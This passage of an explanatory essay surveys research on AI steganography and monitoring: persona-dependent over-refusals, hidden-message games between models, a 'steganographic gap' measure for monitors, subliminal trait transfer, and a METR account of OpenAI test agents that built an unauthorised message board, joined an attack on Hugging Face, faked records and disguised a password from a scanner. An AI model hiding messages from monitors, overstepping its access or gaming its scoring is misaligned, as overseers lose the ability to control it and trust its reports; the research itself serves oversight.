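A model's refusals can also depend on the persona it is given. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) tested models prompted to take on the persona of someone from a particular social group. On routine tasks, such as judging whether a text was polite, the rate of unjustified refusals varied with the persona. The study identified refusals by their opening phrases, so its exact rates may be inaccurate.

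The effect of identity in these experiments was unintended, but companies also build in such effects on purpose. Anthropic is reducing false positives partly by "factoring in a range of account trust signals", according to a help page for Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, which does not list the signals. The company also runs a verification programme that gives life science professionals more permissive biology filters.

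Trust scores have a sound statistical basis, the same one that made wartime watch lists useful. A vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner may send the same question, and no classifier can tell them apart from the text alone, so information about the sender helps. But watch lists also harmed people such as Vivien Kellems, the manufacturer whose private letters leaked. Users with low trust scores face a milder penalty than she did, usually an answer from a weaker model. Because the signals are secret, they can't find out what lowered their scores or how to correct a mistake.

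## AI systems as coded writers under monitoring, 2023 to 2026

A filter on a chatbot checks what a person and a model write to each other. Companies also run models as agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, and these agents write to one another to hand over plans, report results and ask for help. Many models also write out their reasoning before they act. This is far too much text for people to read, so developers use other models to monitor it. If two agents could write sentences that looked routine to the monitor but meant something else to them, they would be like Simmons's prisoners, with the monitor as the warden.

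Discussions of this risk often mix up three different things:

| | Is anyone trying to hide something? | How does it reach the other model? |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden message | Yes, the sender | The reader decodes it, using an agreed code or common ground |
| Private jargon | Not necessarily | The reader understands it from having done the same work |
| Subliminal learning | No, unless a person exploits the effect | Nobody decodes anything, but a model changes when a developer trains it on another model's output |

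A monitor can miss any of these, but an AI system is a coded writer, as Saltykov-Shchedrin was, only when it writes a hidden message.

### Writing for a critic and an inquisitor

Ahuja and colleagues tested how models read allegories and also had them write stories to be judged by an inquisitor who has a file on the author's loyalty. In the full game, called "The Aesopian Author", an invented state bans one topic, such as democracy, and encourages another, such as praise of the monarch. The author writes up to ten stories. The inquisitor and a second reader, the critic, separately decide which topic each story is about. The author succeeds if the critic finds the banned topic and the inquisitor does not. If both find the banned topic, the author gets a strike, and the third strike ends the game with the author's death.

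Gemini 2.5 Pro played both the inquisitor and the critic, so the two readers were equally capable and differed only in what they knew. The inquisitor had its file and a record of its own earlier verdicts. The critic had no file but kept all the stories. The author knew what information each reader had, and could spread a meaning across several harmless-looking stories that only the critic could put together.

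The table gives the average number of stories per game, over 20 invented settings:

| Author | Only the critic saw the banned topic | Neither saw it | Both saw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.20 | 5.15 | 0.85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.30 | 2.60 | 2.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.20 | 5.70 | 1.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 | 1.35 | 2.90 |
| Control, writing only on the encouraged topic | 0.40 | 8.35 | 0.30 |

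The critic sometimes found the banned topic in the control author's stories, even though that author was not hiding anything. This is over-reading, and it probably explains some of the other authors' successes too. GPT-5 succeeded more than five times as often as the control. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also played the control, succeeded only about twice as often when it was trying to convey the topic as when it was not.

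GPT-5 wrote many conforming stories, apparently to win the inquisitor's trust. In the games where it succeeded, it had begun to write texts that were not stories. In a game set in a state that was abolishing personal identity, for example, it wrote neutral official manuals. The inquisitor found them harmless, but the critic read them as a parody in which the author described being forced by the state to write sterile prose. This resembles Loseff's formula, in which forbidden content gets past the censor as dull filler. But a determined critic could read almost any manual this way, and a lucky interpretation counts as a success in the game.

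GPT-5 never succeeded in games where the file described it as disloyal, and its average includes those games. If they were half of the total, it averaged about 4.4 successes per game in the rest. The other models also did much worse when their file described them as disloyal. A suspicious file seems to have protected the inquisitor better than close reading did, though it would also have counted against a disloyal author who wrote something innocent.

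### Hints between partners who know the same stories

The models failed mostly because they made their meaning too obvious. Ahuja and colleagues saw the same fault in a game modelled on the board game *Dixit*. One of four players secretly chooses a picture and gives a clue, and scores only if some but not all of the others identify it. For a picture of a many-headed dragon, GPT-5 offered "Too many heads of department". Depending on the model, 52 to 76 percent of clues were so obvious that all three other players guessed correctly.

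In another version, two copies of a model received the same ten stories and learned which other player had them, while their two opponents received none. With the shared stories, the three strongest models gave 30 to 50 percent fewer obvious clues. When Gemini 2.5 Pro had a picture of a turkey, it alluded to a Thanksgiving dinner in one of the stories, a hint only its partner could follow. The partners still scored about half of what was possible. They often referred to a story but made the picture obvious to everyone anyway.

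Human writers and readers usually have to work out for themselves what they have in common. To see whether models could do this, the researchers gave the same stories to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro but told them about it in only some of the games. The models could remember the last three rounds, so one player's allusions might have alerted the other:

| Model | Told that a partner had the stories? | Clues that used a story | Reasoning that mentioned the shared knowledge | Points for clues, out of about 11 |
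|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 96% | 96% | 5.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 83% | 5% | 6.0 |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 93% | 91% | 4.8 |
| GPT-5 | No | 20% | 10% | 1.2 |

GPT-5 largely stopped using the stories when nobody told it that another player knew them. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept using them and scored at least as well, but its written reasoning almost never showed any recognition of why they helped. It seems to have alluded to the stories just because they were in its instructions. A monitor that searched its reasoning for a plan to send hints would have found almost nothing, even though some hints were getting through.

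These experiments measure ability rather than inclination, because Ahuja and colleagues told the models to communicate so that only some of the players would understand. They tested only models from 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to what the models of late 2026 can do. They also did not compare the models with people. They advise developers not to train models to use subtext, since the skill could help models deceive people or get around filters.

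### Measuring a hidden message by its effects

Unlike the games, real monitoring has no known secret and no referee, and the monitor may receive a message it can't decode. The usual mathematical approach, which Hopper and colleagues followed, is to test whether the suspect text differs from ordinary text.

Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, argue that a monitor can't find coded messages in a model's reasoning by comparing it with innocent reasoning. The monitor would need a collection of examples known to contain no code, and nobody can yet identify such examples. Models also write strangely for harmless reasons. They reproduce a passage of reasoning by OpenAI's o3 model whose wording is so odd that they can't tell whether it is a quirk or an attempt at a code. Conversely, some methods of hiding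 messages produce text with exactly the same statistics as ordinary text, so no comparison could expose them.

Their alternative is to measure how much a message helps different readers. An overseer chooses a task, and two models attempt it with and without the message. The *receiver* is the model that may know the code. The *sentinel* is a trusted model of similar ability that does not know it. The overseer then calculates:

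**Reader's gain = score with the message − score without it**

**Steganographic gap = receiver's gain − sentinel's gain**

**Normalised gap = steganographic gap ÷ receiver's gain**

Each score should be the best the reader can achieve. The gap is zero if both readers gain equally, and the normalised gap is 1 if the message helps only the receiver.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Two models answer 100 questions, first without a message and then with it:

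| | Without the message | With the message | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver | 50 | 90 | 40 |
| Sentinel | 50 | 60 | 10 |

**Steganographic gap = 40 − 10 = 30 points**

**Normalised gap = 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75**

Three-quarters of the help in the message was available only to the receiver.

This conclusion depends on the sentinel being a fair match. If the message is an honest but difficult proof, a sentinel that is worse at mathematics might gain only 10 points. The gap would again be 30 points, even though there is no code. A weak sentinel can also hide a real code. If a partly coded message raises it from 20 to 80, it gains 60 points and the gap is −20. Anwar and colleagues suggest comparing several sentinels, since a gap that persists with very capable ones is better evidence of a code. The closest match to a model is another copy of it, but a copy may also be able to decode the message.

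### Codes made for testing

According to Anwar and colleagues, researchers since 2023 have got models to use hidden codes by instructing or training them to. The models could reason in simple codes but did worse on more complicated tasks. Because this ability was still limited, Anwar and colleagues tested their measure on codes they had created themselves.

The simplest test scrambled some of the words in a model's reasoning about mathematics and general knowledge before showing it to an equally capable sentinel. Each letter in those words was replaced with the one 13 places further along the alphabet. The normalised gap rose steadily from 0, when no words were scrambled, to 1, when all of them were.

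For another test, they trained models to keep track of coin flips using codewords. One model wrote "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails. Another could also write "East" for heads and "West" for tails:

| Receiver's codewords | Codewords the sentinel knew | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|
| All four | None | 0.92 |
| Sun and Moon | None | 0.70 |
| All four | Sun and Moon | 0.29 |
| All four | All four | about 0 |

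In both middle rows, two of the receiver's codewords were new to the sentinel, but the gaps are very different. A reader who already knows one word for heads can perhaps work out the other from context. Sentinels that had to think for longer also discovered more often that "Sun" meant heads, and the gap shrank.

Anwar and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in a cipher that concealed a secret, then asked other models to recover it. The gap grew as they trained the writer on more examples. It was smaller for sentinels based on GPT-4.1 than for those based on the newer GPT-5, which suggests that models related to the writer could partly read its cipher. If so, models in the same family share some common ground from the start. But GPT-5's stricter safeguards may also have kept it from trying to recover the secret.

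The choice of task matters as much as the choice of sentinel. Scrambling letters leaves digits intact, so the sentinel could still get the answer to an arithmetic problem from scrambled reasoning, and the gap was near zero. The sentinel was much worse at finding remarks in the same text about being under evaluation. An overseer who tested only the arithmetic would have concluded that nothing was hidden in the text.

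The gap should also be zero when anyone can read the code. To check this, the researchers trained a model on biased loan decisions in which every English applicant was rejected and every Welsh applicant was approved. The model learned to summarise English applications in a negative tone and Welsh ones in a positive tone without naming the nationality. It then predicted the decision correctly from its own summary 88 percent of the time. An untrained model did just as well because the tone was easy to recognise, so there was no positive gap. A keyword filter for nationalities would still have found little to block.

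An Aesopian text could have a gap of zero for the same reason. Saltykov-Shchedrin's censors understood him but still felt powerless. The gap measures whether a reader can use a message, and a censor who can use it may still be unable to prove what it means.

Anwar and colleagues also discuss research suggesting that penalising a model's visible reasoning can teach it to hide its intent. Tests for coded reasoning are therefore important, but the existing methods have weaknesses. According to the paper, Anthropic was the only leading developer to have published such tests in early 2026. Anthropic has a model reword the reasoning, trains an earlier version of the original model on both wordings, and checks whether the original wording helps more. This test would miss a code that survives rewording, and it would give a false positive if the rewording left out a useful step.

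Wartime cable censors reworded messages in the hope of destroying any code. Anwar and colleagues instead trained a model to reword the coin-flip reasoning so that the sentinel could use the information hidden in it, without changing the receiver's answers. This nearly eliminated the gap between the receiver and the sentinel.

The gap is useful only if an overseer can intercept a message, show it to both readers and watch their responses safely. The message also has to have an effect before the test ends, because a receiver that acted on it a week later would show no gap. A receiver that suspected a test could deliberately do badly, but Anwar and colleagues think this would be hard, because the receiver would have to match the score of a sentinel it can't see.

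### The message board at OpenAI

In July 2026, many AI agents communicated without permission during a test at OpenAI. The most detailed account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, investigated over six days at OpenAI's offices.

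OpenAI was testing the agents on hacking tasks and meant to keep them isolated from one another. The creators of the test estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its tasks are impossible to solve in the required way. Agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found they could leave notes for one another in a system that supplied them with software. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to find out how the test was scored.

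The agents hardly disguised their messages. They wrote in abbreviated English, usually named the sender and the addressee, and used labels such as "ASK", "ANSWER" and "URGENT". They encoded files in standard formats, and METR could decode most of the files. Some agents signed messages cryptographically, which proves who wrote a message but doesn't conceal its contents.

Outsiders still found the messages hard to follow. In the message that started the board, an agent named its task and added "NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA", meaning that no other part of the program it had to attack used the faulty code's output, and that the agent wanted suggestions. Agents called themselves "poisoned" after seeing an answer they could have obtained only by cheating. METR's investigators first thought "PHASEONE" was a project stage, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

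Other agents often understood such messages immediately. METR suggests that they already shared the background because they were copies of the same or similar models working on the same or similar tasks. This private jargon came easily to these agents, although GPT-5 had been poor at noticing unstated common ground in the picture game. The comparison is loose, because the models writing on the board were newer and could often see from the messages what the other agents were working on.

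A secret code would have made the board less useful. Within three hours of the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The board could grow that fast because newcomers could read it without first finding someone to ask for a key.

The agents tried to conceal some of their actions, mostly from programs. At least a fifth of the agents METR examined were clearly interested in tampering with the records of what they had done. They expected an automated scorer to check whether they had obtained their answers legitimately, though OpenAI had not set up such a check. About 7 percent of the records contained faked output, and all the cases METR found were small, obvious experiments. One agent planned to disguise a password so that an automated scanner would not recognise it, much as people misspell words to get past a keyword filter.

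METR found very little reasoning about how to avoid detection by people. The clearest cases included agents that gave malicious files innocent-sounding descriptions. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) likewise concludes that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". Greenblatt, a Redwood researcher, was one of the three investigators, so his summary does not independently confirm METR's finding.

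The channel, which one agent called a "covert mailbox", was more hidden than the messages. It ran through a system that OpenAI had set up for another purpose. METR did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, so we don't know from its work whether anybody was watching. The sequence of events suggests that nobody was reading the messages, or that nobody who read them acted in time. Agents had already used an earlier message board in the same system. On 4 July their heavy use of the system caused an outage, which led to a security investigation. OpenAI replaced the system on 6 July, erasing the old messages, and two days later agents were leaving new ones. Agents that can use tools have therefore built channels that monitors apparently missed, even though the agents did not disguise what they wrote.

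The evidence fits that explanation much better than a secret code, but the investigation was not designed to find such a code. METR received most of its records because they mentioned the message board, so it could easily have missed a message hidden in an agent's ordinary work. It also had to use GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, since a single record could be millions of words long. About 5 percent of the agents involved were copies of the same model. METR did not notice GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but could not rule it out. Anyone choosing a model to monitor agents would face the same difficulty, because the models that understand the agents best may also be the hardest to trust.

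### Traits that pass through training data

In subliminal learning, one model picks up a tendency from another without any message passing between them. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) first described the effect on an Anthropic research blog. The full study, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, appeared in *Nature* in April 2026.

The researchers told one model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They threw out every answer that contained anything except numbers and basic punctuation. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12 percent of the time before training and more than 60 percent of the time afterwards. Students trained on numbers from a teacher that had not been told it loved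 owls showed no comparable change.

Harmful behaviour passed from teacher to student in the same way. The teacher was a model that had begun to give hostile and dangerous answers after training on insecure code. The researchers also removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the student's training data. The student still gave harmful answers to neutral questions almost 10 percent of the time, compared with less than 1 percent for students of well-behaved teachers.

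The preference for owls passed reliably only between models that had the same starting point, or nearly the same. If the numbers had contained a hidden statement about owls, a different model should have been able to learn from it too. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o could influence each other, apparently because OpenAI had built both from the same initial model. When Cloud and colleagues put the numbers in a model's prompt instead of training the model on them, its preferences did not change. An agent therefore can't acquire a trait this way just by reading another agent's messages.

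Their explanation concerns a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine how it behaves. Suppose the teacher and the student start with the same parameters. A small step of training on some task moves the teacher's parameters in the direction *t*. A developer then trains the student to imitate the teacher's answers on any other subject, which moves the student's parameters in the direction *s*. Cloud and colleagues prove that:

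***t* · *s* ≥ 0**

The dot is the inner product, which is positive when two movements go partly in the same direction and negative when they go partly in opposite directions. Unless the inner product is exactly zero, which is extremely rare, imitating the teacher's answers makes the student slightly better at whatever the teacher had learned, even if the answers are unrelated to that. The proof covers one small step and does not predict how strong the effect will be after full training.

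Cloud and colleagues also demonstrated the effect in a small network for recognising handwritten digits. The student trained on random images instead of digits, imitating extra outputs of the teacher that had no assigned meaning, and still became good at recognising digits. This worked only if the two networks began with the same or closely matched parameters.

A filter can't decode such data because the numbers have no meaning. Cloud and colleagues therefore recommend tracking which models produced the training data. Companies that train new models on the output of older ones face a real risk. A malicious person could also exploit the effect, though the conditions may be hard to meet.

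*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect was much more fragile than the first study suggested. LoRA is a training method that saves computing resources by leaving a model's original parameters unchanged and adding a small set of adjustments. The effect was strongest when this set was medium-sized, and it disappeared when the researchers adjusted all the parameters instead.

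It also depended on the short introduction that a model receives before each conversation. In one experiment, the original model named the wolf as its favourite animal 8.9 percent of the time. After training, this rose to 50.4 percent when the test began with the same introduction as the training, a line identifying the model as Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. Without that line, it rose to 12.9 percent.

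These experiments used small models that anyone can download. Nief and colleagues could not repeat the original work on OpenAI's models under the same controls, because OpenAI does not disclose how its training service works. LoRA also does not explain the result with handwritten digits, so their title overstates what they can show. Still, their findings suggest that subliminal learning is an unreliable way to smuggle a trait into somebody else's model. The smuggler would need to know which base model the developer would train, and hope for a suitable training method and the right introduction.
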